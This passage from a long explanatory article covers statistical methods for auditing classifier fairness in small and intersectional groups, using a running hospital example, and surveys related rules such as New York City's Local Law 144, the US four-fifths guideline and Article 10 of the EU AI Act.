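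With TPRs of 80% and 70% and the best possible stake, reaching $20 takes about 225 pairs on average, almost the same as the 230 needed for a one-sided test of fixed size. But if the true gap is 20 points instead of 10, it takes only about 65 pairs. A real auditor doesn't know the best stake and has to learn it during the audit, which takes more pairs. Chugg and colleagues found that their test usually needed less data than repeated ordinary tests corrected for the number of tests. The test can also use weights when the sample doesn't match the population.

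Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested a different stopping rule with a tolerance of 5 points. On the Adult income data, it detected a 17-point gap in selection rates after an average of 191 people, out of a maximum of 4,000. But with a TPR gap of 7.5 points, 80% of the runs used all 3,362 positives without reaching a conclusion. This isn't surprising, since a fixed-size test would need about 4,500 positives per group to show that TPRs of 80% and 72.5% differ by more than 5 points. The researchers report that a fixed sample always gave the right answer here, but that sample was the same full set of positives they had used to calculate the right answer. Their stopping rule also has no exact guarantee on its false alarm rate.

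Adaptive methods choose which cases to test next. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) fit two imitations of the audited model to its answers so far, one with the largest gap consistent with those answers and one with the smallest. They then query the real model on the cases where the two imitations disagree most. For a hate speech classifier that they had deliberately biased, this took 144 queries to estimate the gap in AUC to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for random sampling within groups. However, the method assumes that the auditor already has the true label and group of every case, so it helps an outside auditor who pays for each query but not a hospital that is short of labelled patients.

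### Practical limits

Many datasets don't record the protected attribute, which Singh and colleagues name as an open problem for planning. If auditors guess it, their errors make gaps between groups look smaller. For example, if a fifth of the positives assigned to each group belong to the other, actual TPRs of 80% and 70% appear as 78% and 72%. Detecting a 6-point gap instead of a 10-point one takes nearly three times as many people.

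Collecting the attribute, or more records, can also raise privacy concerns. Hartmann and colleagues note that large audits may conflict with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to limit the personal data they process.

Combining attributes quickly produces groups that are too small for adequate statistical power. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical AI, 75% of the groups defined by one attribute were large enough, compared with 31% of those defined by two attributes and none of those defined by three.

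Some groups are also small in the whole population. If a region has only 400 members of a minority and 10% of them have the disease, an audit can include at most 40 positives, however people are sampled, which is too few to reach the 165 needed to detect a 10-point gap. Testing all 400 would show exactly how many of the 40 ill people the classifier misses, but its error rate for future patients from the group would still be uncertain.

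## What can be concluded about a group that is still too small?

If a region has only 40 positive cases from some minority, no sampling plan can produce more. An auditor can still work out which conclusions a group that small can support, and can add information from elsewhere, such as a prior belief, results for other groups or records without labels. This makes the estimate less variable, but it can also make a badly served group look like the others.

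### The resolution limit

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate how large a group must be for even the most extreme disparity in selection rates to be statistically significant. If a classifier rejects 90% of the population, it will reject all ten members of a small group about 35% of the time by chance. At this rejection rate, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

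That figure follows from the Bayesian test described below. If the classifier accepts none of the n members, the upper limit on the group's acceptance rate is

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1))

The group is large enough once this falls below the population's acceptance rate.

| Share of the population rejected | Smallest group in which total rejection is significant |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 70% | 10 |
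| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 71 |
| 99% | 367 |

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the range below the limit a "no-power zone". Power is still low just above the limit. If a classifier has a 5% chance of accepting each member of a group of 35 and a 10% chance of accepting anyone else, it will reject all 35 only 17% of the time, and if it accepts even one, the result is inconclusive.

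For the TPR, the limit depends on the number of positives. In the hospital example, the classifier catches 80% of ill majority patients. By the same calculation, if there were two ill minority patients and it missed both, the difference would be significant (an exact test would require three). Extreme harm is therefore easy to show when mistakes are rare in the majority. With 15 ill minority patients, though, the classifier would have to miss at least seven for the difference to be significant. Even catching all 15 would not show that it works better for the minority, because that requires at least 16 ill patients.

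### A test that adapts to group size

Ferrara and colleagues test each group as follows:

1. Count the people in four cells: accepted and rejected members of the group, and accepted and rejected people outside it.
2. If every cell has at least 30 people, use the simple (Wald) interval for the gap.
3. Otherwise, use a Bayesian interval. Add one to each count, draw many plausible pairs of acceptance rates from the resulting distribution, and compute the gap for each pair. The middle 95% of these gaps form the interval.
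4. Report a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

The researchers derive the large-sample formula for selection rates, then prove a general version that covers other rates computed from the confusion matrix. To test the true positive rate (TPR), an auditor applies the same steps to only the people whose true label is positive. The hospital's cells would then be 9, 6, 600 and 150, so it would use the Bayesian interval, which runs from just below zero to about 45 points. When the researchers tested the TPR on Adult and COMPAS, the intervals were wider because fewer people were included. They leave tests of other error rates to future work.

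The main experiments split each of four data sets 20 times into training and test data, and compared the new test with a fixed rule that reports any gap above 10 points. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed rule reported a disparity in about half of the splits, while the new test never did. In a large Adult group, the new test found a significant gap that was smaller than 10 points. Using a threshold of 30 instead of 10 made little difference. In Adult, the total number of disparities found was 1,097 with a threshold of 30 and 1,098 with 10.

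These comparisons show that the verdicts are steadier, but not that they are right, because nobody knows the true gaps in these data sets. A test with little power will also return "not significant" in split after split, whether or not the classifier treats the group fairly.

The Bayesian interval matters most for the smallest groups. One subgroup in the Adult dataset had only two people in the test set, both rejected. The simple and bootstrap intervals for the gap both ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points. The Bayesian interval ran from −19 to +49 points, which better reflects the uncertainty of an estimate based on two people.

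### What a prior does to fifteen cases

Bayesian estimation starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the auditor believes about a rate before seeing the data. For a TPR, a convenient prior works like a set of imaginary patients. A flat prior, which treats every TPR from 0% to 100% as equally likely, is worth one caught patient and one missed patient. The auditor adds the real patients to the imaginary ones:

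mean TPR = (caught + imaginary caught) / (all real patients + all imaginary patients)

If the classifier catches 9 of 15 patients, a flat prior gives an estimated TPR of 10/17 = 59%. If the classifier has a TPR of about 80% in many other groups and the auditor instead uses a prior equivalent to 20 patients, 16 of them caught, the estimate is 25/35 = 71%.

| 9 of 15 caught | Flat prior | Prior worth 20 cases at 80% |
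|---|---|---|
| Mean TPR | 59% | 71% |
| 95% credible interval | 35% to 80% | 56% to 85% |
| Probability that the TPR is below 80% | 97% | 87% |
| Probability that the TPR is below 70% | 82% | 41% |

A 95% credible interval contains the true rate with 95% probability if the prior is right. The second interval is narrower, but more than half of its effective sample size comes from the prior rather than from real patients. Using this prior means assuming that TPRs in groups like this one vary around 80% with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

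If that belief is right and the group's true TPR is 80%, the prior reduces the typical error of the estimate from 10 points with the raw rate to 4 points. If the true TPR is 60%, the typical error is about 13 points with either estimate, but the raw rate is too high about as often as it is too low, while the prior pulls the average estimate up to 71%. A prior built from well-served groups therefore makes harm harder to detect in a group that is served less well. The chance of finding a significant gap against a majority TPR of 80% falls from 39% with the flat prior to about 10%.

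Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on label counts in the training data. For 12 men over 65 in Adult's Asian-Pacific Islander category, the strongest of these priors cut the width of the interval from 35 points to 17 without extra test cases. However, any prejudice in the training labels also affects the result.

### Borrowing from groups that share an attribute

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) study groups defined by several attributes. Their test set of 5,000 diabetes patients includes 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by race, age and gender have fewer than 25 patients.

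Their method estimates all 32 rates together, so that results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80 help to estimate the rate for those six:

group's rate = baseline + race effect + age effect + gender effect + effect specific to the group

The model can also include clinical facts, such as how often the group's patients were in hospital in the previous year. The fit minimises the squared distance from the measured rates, giving larger groups more weight, plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the effects. Because the model returns the raw rates with no penalty and gives every group the same rate with a very large one, the researchers choose a penalty in between by checking which one best predicts data held back from the fit.

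The improvement could be measured because the full set of 73,988 hospital admissions was treated as the truth and test sets of 5,000 were drawn from it. The estimates were much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The 95% intervals contained the truth about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower. Two older, simpler methods that pull estimates towards an average were about as accurate, but they lack a standard way of computing intervals. The rate at which the intervals contained the truth was averaged over all groups, so the intervals for an unusual group could still be poor.

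The method assumes that effects specific to one combination of attributes are mostly small. Suppose the TPR is 80% for white men and 75% for both white women and Black men. If the effects of race and gender simply add up, the TPR for Black women would be 70%. If it is actually 50%, the group effect must be −20 points, and with only a few Black women in the data, the penalty may remove most of that effect. The method is therefore weakest at detecting the kind of harm that leads many auditors to look at intersections. Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" to describe disadvantages of Black women that neither race nor gender explains alone.

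An auditor needs enough people to test whether a combination of attributes matters. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed speech recognition errors in 4,282 recordings and found a combined effect of race and gender when they treated the recordings as independent. But only 105 people had made the recordings, and the evidence disappeared when the researchers averaged each speaker's errors first. They conclude that the data could not settle the question. They also consider the lack of detectable differences in false negative rates among the diabetes patients inconclusive.

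### Using records without labels

The hospital may have scores for hundreds of minority patients without knowing which of them are ill. If it knows what risk each score implies, it can estimate the TPR anyway. Suppose the classifier flags 180 of 600 minority patients, and that 50% of flagged patients and one in seven of the others are ill. That makes 90 ill patients among the flagged and 60 among the rest:

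TPR = 90 / (90 + 60) = 60%

The minority's risks are hard to know, and they differ from the majority's because the classifier misses a larger share of ill patients in the minority. In the majority, 57% of flagged patients and 7.7% of the others are ill. If the hospital applied these figures to the minority, it would count 103 ill patients among the flagged and 32 among the rest, and estimate the TPR at 76%. Almost all of the 20-point gap would disappear from the estimate. Another 10,000 unlabelled patients would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

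Scores calibrated on the majority can mislead badly, so the hospital needs labels from the minority. With its 60 labelled minority patients, it could estimate the two risks as 9/18 and 6/42. Unlimited unlabelled records would then reduce the margin of error for the minority's TPR from about 25 percentage points to 21. Detailed scores can help more than a yes-or-no prediction, but the minority's labels still limit what the hospital can learn.

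In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) convert scores into risks with a curve that has three parameters for each group. They fit the curves to the labelled people and apply them to the unlabelled ones. The table shows the average error of the estimated TPR gap, in points, with 200 labelled people in total.

| Data set, attribute and classifier | Raw rates | Flat prior | With unlabelled records |
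|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender, logistic regression | 15.8 | 14.0 | 4.6 |
| Bank, age, logistic regression | 17.7 | 15.9 | 4.2 |
| COMPAS, gender, logistic regression | 10.0 | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| Adult, gender, naive Bayes | 15.0 | 13.4 | 11.5 |

The method fails in the last row, where the error was 11.7 points with 40 labels and still 11.5 with 200. The scores came from naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as unrelated, which often makes its scores too extreme. The curve probably had the wrong shape to correct them, and extra labels don't fix that. Ji and colleagues also found that the intervals became overconfident as labels accumulated. For race in Adult, the 95% intervals from a neural network's scores contained the true gap 99.9% of the time with 10 labels but 92.3% with 100.

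The model gives each group its own curve but assumes that the curves are similar, so a minority with few labels gets a curve close to the majority's. This prevented some very large errors that occurred when Ji and colleagues fitted each group separately. But for race in the Adult dataset, where 86% of people are white, separate curves did slightly better (an error of 2.7 points in the accuracy gap against 3.5, with 100 labels and a neural network). They prove that the error in the accuracy gap is at most the sum of the two groups' average errors in risk. This bound does not apply to the TPR. In the hospital example, the majority's risks are wrong for the minority by less than 7 points on average, but the TPR is wrong by 16.

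*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes a method that learns from the scores of several classifiers. In predictions for hospital patients, it reduced the error of group estimates by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using labelled data alone. But the method estimates the risk for each set of scores and applies that estimate regardless of group. This works only if the same scores imply the same risk in every group, which is false in the hospital example. The reported reductions are also averages over groups, so they may be smaller for the smallest groups.

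*Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* criticises the three-number curve because a wrong curve produces "biased, albeit very precise" results. Its method, described in the last section, also estimates each unlabelled person's risk, but it forces the predicted number of positives to match the labelled data among both the flagged and unflagged people in each group. The estimate then approaches the truth as labels accumulate, even if the model of risk is wrong. In two medical audits, this roughly halved the variance. The guarantee requires many randomly sampled labels in every group, so it is of little use for a group with 15 positives.

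### Testing many small groups at once

An auditor who tests 58 groups at the 5% level should expect about three false alarms even if the classifier treats every group equally. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95%. A simple remedy for this multiple testing problem is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 58 groups, it makes each margin of error 1.7 times as wide, so the hospital's margin of 25 points would become about 42.

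Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer a less wasteful correction, based on the fact that groups overlap. If a sample happens to include an unusual number of false positives among Black men, the results for all men and all Black people shift too. Their method works as follows:

1. Resample the test data with replacement.
2. For each group, calculate how far the disparity has moved from its original measured value.
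3. Scale the moves to allow for group size, and record the largest.
4. Repeat many times, and use the value that 95% of these largest moves stay below to set every group's margin.

In large samples, all the resulting limits hold at once 95% of the time. Without the scaling in step 3, estimates for the smallest groups would vary the most and make every group's margin huge. With the scaling, the margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, as usual, for groups above a chosen minimum size, such as 1% of the data. Below that minimum, halving a group's size makes its margin four times as wide instead of 1.4 times. The scaling keeps the limits useful for larger groups by making them wider for the smallest.

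Cherian and Candès distinguish between certifying a group, by showing that any disparity is acceptably small, and flagging a group that the classifier serves badly. Because a false certificate does more damage than a false flag, they require all certificates to be right at once but only limit the expected share of flags that are wrong. Statisticians also call this share the false discovery rate, but here it refers to groups wrongly flagged, not people wrongly accepted. In the COMPAS data, they tested 58 combinations of race, gender and age for FPRs more than 5 percentage points above average, with a 10% limit on false flags. Most very small groups will receive neither a flag nor a certificate, which leaves open whether the classifier serves them badly.

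### Who has to prove what?

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) that the usual fairness measures become meaningless for very small groups, because they compare measured rates without allowing for uncertainty. In a group of one, accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so requiring measured rates to be roughly equal makes no sense. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, and Himmelreich and colleagues estimate that a European audit could involve 2,592 combinations.

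They also reject Kearns and colleagues' 2018 proposal to multiply each group's gap by its share of the data. If the weighted gap must stay below 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, since even a gap of 100 percentage points would pass. Weighting therefore lowers the standard for small groups, many of which are disadvantaged. It also discourages collecting more data on a badly served group, because doing so raises the group's weight and makes the classifier look less fair.

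Their alternative is to ask whether the classifier works well enough for every group, instead of equally well. The auditor sets a minimum standard and chooses who bears the burden of proof. An "optimist" accepts the classifier unless some group's result is significantly below the standard. A "pessimist" rejects it unless every group's result is significantly above. Both use the limits

measured rate ± 1.64 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n)

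For the hospital's 9 out of 15, the lower and upper limits are 39% and 81%. If the minimum TPR is 75%, the optimist would accept the classifier and the pessimist would reject it. If the hospital then found 60 ill minority patients and the classifier caught 36 of them, the upper limit would fall to 70% and the optimist would reject it too. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that a company facing an optimist therefore has a reason not to look for more patients. A pessimist would give the company a reason to look for them.

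They tested these incentives on 18 data sets by training classifiers on growing portions of a group, and even the optimist's measure tended to improve. But they tested each classifier on all of the group's members, including the ones it was trained on, so it may have memorized some of them. The experiment also provides little evidence about the incentive to collect test data for a classifier that is already finished.

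The formula needs replacing for tiny groups because it has the flaws of the simple interval. If a group has one ill patient and the classifier catches that patient, both limits are 100%, and the pessimist would accept the classifier as perfect for the group. The exact lower limit is 5%. With exact limits, a classifier can't pass a 75% standard for a group with fewer than 11 ill patients, even if it catches them all. A strict pessimist would therefore reject every classifier used on a population with very small groups. That may be right for a risky medical device, but it would rule out many harmless uses.

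Himmelreich and colleagues mostly set aside multiple testing and suggest the Bonferroni correction only for groups that do not overlap. The correction is also valid for overlapping groups, though stricter than necessary.

### Merging and dropping groups

Auditors often merge small groups into a category such as "other" or leave them out. Herlihy and colleagues warn that both practices can hide harms to these groups.

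Merging small groups gives a more precise estimate, but only for the combined group. Suppose the classifier catches 9 of the hospital's 15 ill minority patients and 39 of 45 ill patients from other small groups. The merged TPR is 48/60 = 80%, the same as the majority's, with a margin of error of only 10 points. The audit would look reassuring, although the classifier catches 60% of ill patients in the first group and 87% in the others.

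Merging can also reveal a problem that the groups share. If ten minorities each have 15 ill patients and the classifier catches 9 in each, every group's result is inconclusive on its own. Across all ten, the classifier catches 90 out of 150, or 60% with a margin of 8 points, which is clearly below 80%. This shows that the classifier works badly for these minorities on average, but not that it does so for each one. Merging makes most sense when the auditor has a reason to expect the same problem in each group, such as skin tone in an image classifier, and chooses the categories before seeing the results.

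Dropping the ten groups would remove all 150 patients from the audit. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) points out that ignoring subgroups with too few samples does not ensure fairness even for the wider groups that contain them. If the dropped patients are all women, the TPR for women would no longer include the women the classifier serves worst. An auditor who can't report a separate rate for a small group can still count its members in every larger group they belong to.

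## How should an auditor report an uncertain gap and act on it?

The hospital in the earlier example caught 9 of 15 ill minority patients (60%) and 80% of ill majority patients. The gap is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 44. Someone still has to decide whether to keep using the classifier.

To turn the interval into a decision, the hospital has to set its tolerance before testing. If it is 5 points, there are four possible results:

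- The whole interval is above 5 points, so the gap is too large.
- The whole interval is between −5 and 5, so any gap is acceptable.
- The interval is above zero but includes 5, so there is a gap, but it may be tolerable.
- The interval fits none of these descriptions, so the result is inconclusive.

The hospital's result is inconclusive, because the data are compatible with both equal treatment and a gap of 40 points.

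### Proving a violation or raising an alert

The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on the decision it will inform. A regulator who wants to ban a classifier should be fairly sure that the gap exceeds the tolerance. A hospital deciding whether to investigate a classifier further can accept more false alarms in return for missing fewer real problems. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) proposes separate tests for the two purposes.

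Their certification test uses empirical likelihood. This gives each person in the data a weight, and keeps the weights as equal as possible while making the weighted average match the gap under test. The more unequal the weights have to be, the worse that gap fits the data. For yes-or-no outcomes, the calculation reduces to a formula that the hospital can apply to its six missed patients:

1. Take the majority's miss rate of 20% as the reference. With a tolerance of 5 points, the highest acceptable miss rate for the minority is 25%.
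2. Compare how well the data fit 25% with how well they fit the measured rate of 40%:

 T = 2 × [6 × ln(0.40/0.25) + 9 × ln(0.60/0.75)] = 1.62

3. Declare a violation if T is above 2.71. In large samples, a classifier exactly at the tolerance then has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and one well within the tolerance has almost none.

The hospital cannot declare a violation. The test gives a p-value of 10%, but it relies on a large-sample approximation. The exact probability that a classifier with a 25% miss rate would miss at least six of 15 patients is 15%. If the hospital accepted a 20% false alarm rate for screening, the same six misses would trigger an alert.

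The screening tests that Tang and colleagues propose are more complicated. They split the group into random halves and pair people across the halves. The more sensitive version raises an alert if the sums of the pairs put the gap above the tolerance at a loose level, such as 8%. It also raises one if the differences within the pairs look unusual, which happens 5% of the time by chance. But both people in a pair belong to the same group, so their difference contains no information about the group's gap. An ordinary one-sided test with a higher false alarm rate does better, as the paper's large-sample formulas imply:

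| Chance of declaring a violation or raising an alert | Certification test | Screening test | Ordinary one-sided test at 12.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap well within the tolerance | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Gap equal to the tolerance | 5% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Gap one standard error above it | 26% | 38% | 44% |
| Gap two standard errors above it | 64% | 74% | 80% |

The more groups an audit tests, the more false alarms a sensitive test raises. In one simulation, Tang and colleagues divided 1,000 people into 26 groups, about 38 in each, and applied a standard correction for multiple testing. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the certification test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the more sensitive screening test did so in 90%. When half the groups exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation, the screening test found 58% of them and the certification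 test found 19%. About 16% of the screening test's flags were wrong, compared with 4% of the certification test's. A flag from the screening test is therefore a reason to collect more data, but not evidence for a penalty.

### The COMPAS result depends on the tolerance

Tang and colleagues applied their tests to COMPAS. They compared precision, the share of people labelled high-risk who went on to reoffend, not the TPR or FPR. Precision was higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the certification test found with 90% confidence that the difference was at least 2.5 points. That is enough to certify a violation if the tolerance is 1 point, but not if it is 3 points.

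That lower limit is too high, because the calculation treats the white defendants' precision as known exactly. In the COMPAS data, 1,369 of the 2,174 Black defendants labelled high-risk reoffended (63.0%), as did 505 of the 854 white defendants (59.1%). The standard error is 1.0 point for the Black defendants' rate, 1.7 for the white defendants' rate, and 2.0 for the difference. Including both errors reduces the 90% lower limit from 2.5 points to 1.3. At 95% confidence the limit is 0.6, so the gap is no longer a violation even with a tolerance of 1 point. The theory behind the test assumes that the reference rate has negligible error, which is a poor assumption when the reference group is the smaller one.

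The largest differences were in subgroups. Precision for white women under 25 was at least 15 points below the overall average, again with 90% confidence. The researchers also report a deficit of at least 12 points for white women over 45, based on only 27 people. They left out six groups of women with fewer than eight members each, and they did not correct these confidence limits for the number of subgroups.

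### When "inconclusive" counts as a pass

An inconclusive result can easily become a pass. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a procedure in which the auditor tests whether every group's gap is zero. If the p-value is 5% or more, the algorithm returns "Model fairness certified". For the hospital's 15 patients, the p-value is about 8%, so the classifier would be certified as fair after missing 40% of ill minority patients and 20% of ill majority patients.

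Under this rule, the harm from missing data falls on patients, and the company that sells the classifier loses nothing. If the true TPRs are 60% for minority patients and 80% for majority patients, the classifier would usually pass an audit with 15 cases, but it would miss 200 more of every 1,000 ill patients in the minority than in the majority.

Treating every inconclusive result as a failure, as the pessimist in the last section does, causes other harms. With a minimum TPR of 75% and 15 ill minority patients, a classifier with a true TPR of 80% in both groups would have only a 3.5% chance of passing. The company would lose a sale, and patients from both groups would lose a tool that might be better than what the hospital had before.

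A better rule would keep "inconclusive" as a separate result and specify who must resolve it and by when. Without a deadline, a provisional approval has the same practical effect as a pass. The company should usually pay for more testing, since it profits from the classifier and may be able to pool data from several hospitals.

### Mitigate, collect data, monitor or do nothing?

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a framework for choosing what to do about a gap. It uses four measurements:

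- the size of the gap
- the probability that the true gap is larger than some threshold that matters
- the width of the confidence interval
- the number of positive cases in the group.

The decision-maker then decides how much evidence to require based on context, such as the downsides of acting, the harm from waiting and whether the action is reversible. Strong, precise evidence from a large enough group calls for mitigation, such as retraining the model. If the gap may be important but there is too little evidence, the recommendation is to collect more data. A weaker sign of a problem calls for monitoring, and little sign of one calls for no action.

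The hospital's gap is 20 points, with an interval about 45 points wide and 15 positive cases. With a flat prior, the probability that the minority's TPR is more than 5 points below the majority's is about 92%. The recommendation depends on the cut-offs. If the hospital requires a 90% probability and at least 10 positive cases, with no limit on the interval's width, it should mitigate. If it requires 30 positive cases, it should collect more data. If it also wants an interval no wider than 20 points, it will need about 100 ill minority patients. If only gaps of more than 10 points matter, the probability falls to 82%, which is too low for the 90% requirement regardless of the minimum number of cases.

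Fan and Wang compared the framework with simpler rules in simulations. The average loss gives more weight to missed bias than to false alarms, which are cases where someone acts on a gap that did not justify it.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the measured gap alone | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Use only the confidence interval | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
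| Use only a practical threshold | 29.4% | 30.1% | 1.395 |
| Always mitigate | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
| Full framework | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

The framework cut false alarms by 90% and missed bias by 70% compared with acting on the gap alone, but it cut the average cost by only 19%. Most of its remaining cost probably comes from cases where it recommended monitoring or collecting more data. Those recommendations avoid both kinds of error in the table, but they take time and money, and any harm continues in the meantime. The figures for "always mitigate" are odd, since a rule that always acts should have 100% false alarms and no missed bias.

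Fan and Wang then tuned the cut-offs in one simulated setting and tested them in five others. In four, the average loss was within 2% of the lowest achievable in that setting. In the fifth, where real bias was very rare, it was 54.5% above the lowest achievable, compared with 27.8% for the original cut-offs, because the tuned cut-offs delayed action too long while evidence was gathered. Fan and Wang suggest that rare but serious harms may need pooled data, informative priors or precautionary action.

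They also applied the framework to 38 audits of benchmark data sets. A rule based on the gap alone recommended mitigation in 32. The framework recommended mitigation in only 8 of those, more data in 20 and monitoring in 4. Nobody knows which gaps were real, so it is unclear how many of the 24 changed recommendations were improvements. Recommending more data also doesn't help much when a group cannot get any larger. For example, a hospital that requires 100 positive cases before acting could never act in the region described earlier, which has only 40.

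### An audit record for 15 cases

A report that gives only "60% against 80%, not significant" omits most of what a reader needs. In the record below, we assume that the hospital also ran an attribute-flip test, in which changing the recorded ethnicity altered none of the minority patients' predictions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the classifier miss more ill minority patients than ill majority patients? Tolerance of 5 points, set before testing. |
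| Sample | 60 minority patients (15 ill) and 3,000 majority patients (750 ill), chosen at random within each group |
| Ill patients | Minority: 9 caught, 6 missed. Majority: 600 caught, 150 missed. |
| Healthy patients | Minority: 9 flagged, 36 not flagged. Majority: 450 flagged, 1,800 not flagged. |
| TPR (95% Wilson interval) | Minority 60% (36% to 80%), majority 80% (77% to 83%) |
| TPR gap (95% Newcombe interval) | 20 points against the minority (−0.4 to 44) |
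| FPR gap (95% Newcombe interval) | 0 points (−9 to 14) |
| Attribute-flip test | 0 of 60 minority predictions changed (95% upper limit 5%) |
| Result | Inconclusive for both error rates |
| What the hospital cannot say | That the classifier works equally well for both groups, that the gap exceeds the tolerance, or what caused the gap |
| Next step | Test about 220 more minority patients by a set date. Until then, have a doctor review the minority patients whom the classifier does not flag. |

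Passing the flip test rules out heavy direct use of recorded ethnicity, but it does not make the TPR gap less worrying, because a classifier that wrongly applies the majority's cut-off to everyone also passes.

The proposed 220 patients would bring the total to about 280, of whom about 70 should be ill. If the true gap is 20 points, that gives about an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 5 points. The hospital should add all these patients to the record whatever the results, and should not stop adding them as soon as the gap looks small.

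The interim review takes few resources and is easy to reverse. The classifier did not flag 42 minority patients, 6 of whom were ill, so doctors would find about one missed case for every seven patients they reviewed. If the hospital doesn't want to treat patients differently by ethnicity, it could review everyone who scores just below the cut-off.

### New York City's 2% rule

Laws and official guidelines deal with small groups in different ways. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the details. The department issued the rule on April 6, 2023, and enforcement was due to begin on July 5, according to Epstein Becker & Green's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New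 Enforcement Date* (2023).

The auditor computes each category's selection rate and divides it by the highest rate. This gives an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If a tool produces scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each category scoring above the median. Neither calculation uses true labels, so the audit does not measure error rates.

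An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still include the justification for the exclusion, the category's number of applicants, and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

The rule includes an invented example with 2,571 applicants, in which the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women (41.2%) and 215 of 412 white men (52.2%). The women's impact ratio is 0.789, the only one below 0.8 among the 14 combinations of sex and race. Selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor could leave this ratio out because the women are 0.7% of the data.

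A 2% share is a poor guide to whether a rate is reliable. In a data set of a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a category of 19,000 people even though its rate is very precise. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's other example has 168 applicants, so categories of four people make up 2.4% of the data and the auditor must include them. One of those categories ties for the highest scoring rate, 75%, and the auditor compares every other category's rate with that figure.

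If an employer has too little data of its own for a "statistically significant" audit, it may use test data and explain where they came from. The rule does not define "statistically significant" or set a minimum number of people.

### The US four-fifths guideline

The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under section 4D, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The section makes an exception for differences that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may consider the selection procedure's results over a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically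 significant.

New York's example shows why these qualifications matter. The ratio for the 17 women is below four-fifths, but their selection rate is only 0.9 standard errors from the white men's. The ratio for Black men passes at 0.806, but their selection rate (95 of 226) is 2.5 standard errors below the white men's.

The guideline also concerns selection rates. The hospital's classifier flags 30% of minority patients and 35% of majority patients, a ratio of 0.86, so it would pass a four-fifths test even though it misses ill minority patients at twice the majority's rate. The 60 minority patients make up just under 2% of the hospital's data, so an auditor applying New York's rule could leave out their ratio.

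The Guidelines may not last much longer. The DOJ Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch, concluded on June 9 that they "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the federal law against employment discrimination. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its regulations. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former agency leaders object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

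The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has proposed rescinding the Guidelines and sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and the rule would not affect other agencies' use of the Guidelines. The commission does not appear to have issued the rule by early December.

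New York's rule could be affected too, because it takes its racial and ethnic categories from a federal form, the EEO-1. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to file it.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with appropriate statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on. Providers must also look for likely biases and for gaps in the data. In exceptional cases they may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias.

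Under the original Act, these duties were to apply to uses such as hiring from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, so a provider needs to check which date is now in force.

Unlike the two American rules, Article 10 applies to training data as well as test data, and it does not prescribe a fairness measure. It also sets no minimum group size. A test set that mirrors the population could be called representative and still contain only 15 ill minority patients. Whether that is "sufficiently" representative depends on how large a gap the provider needs to detect.
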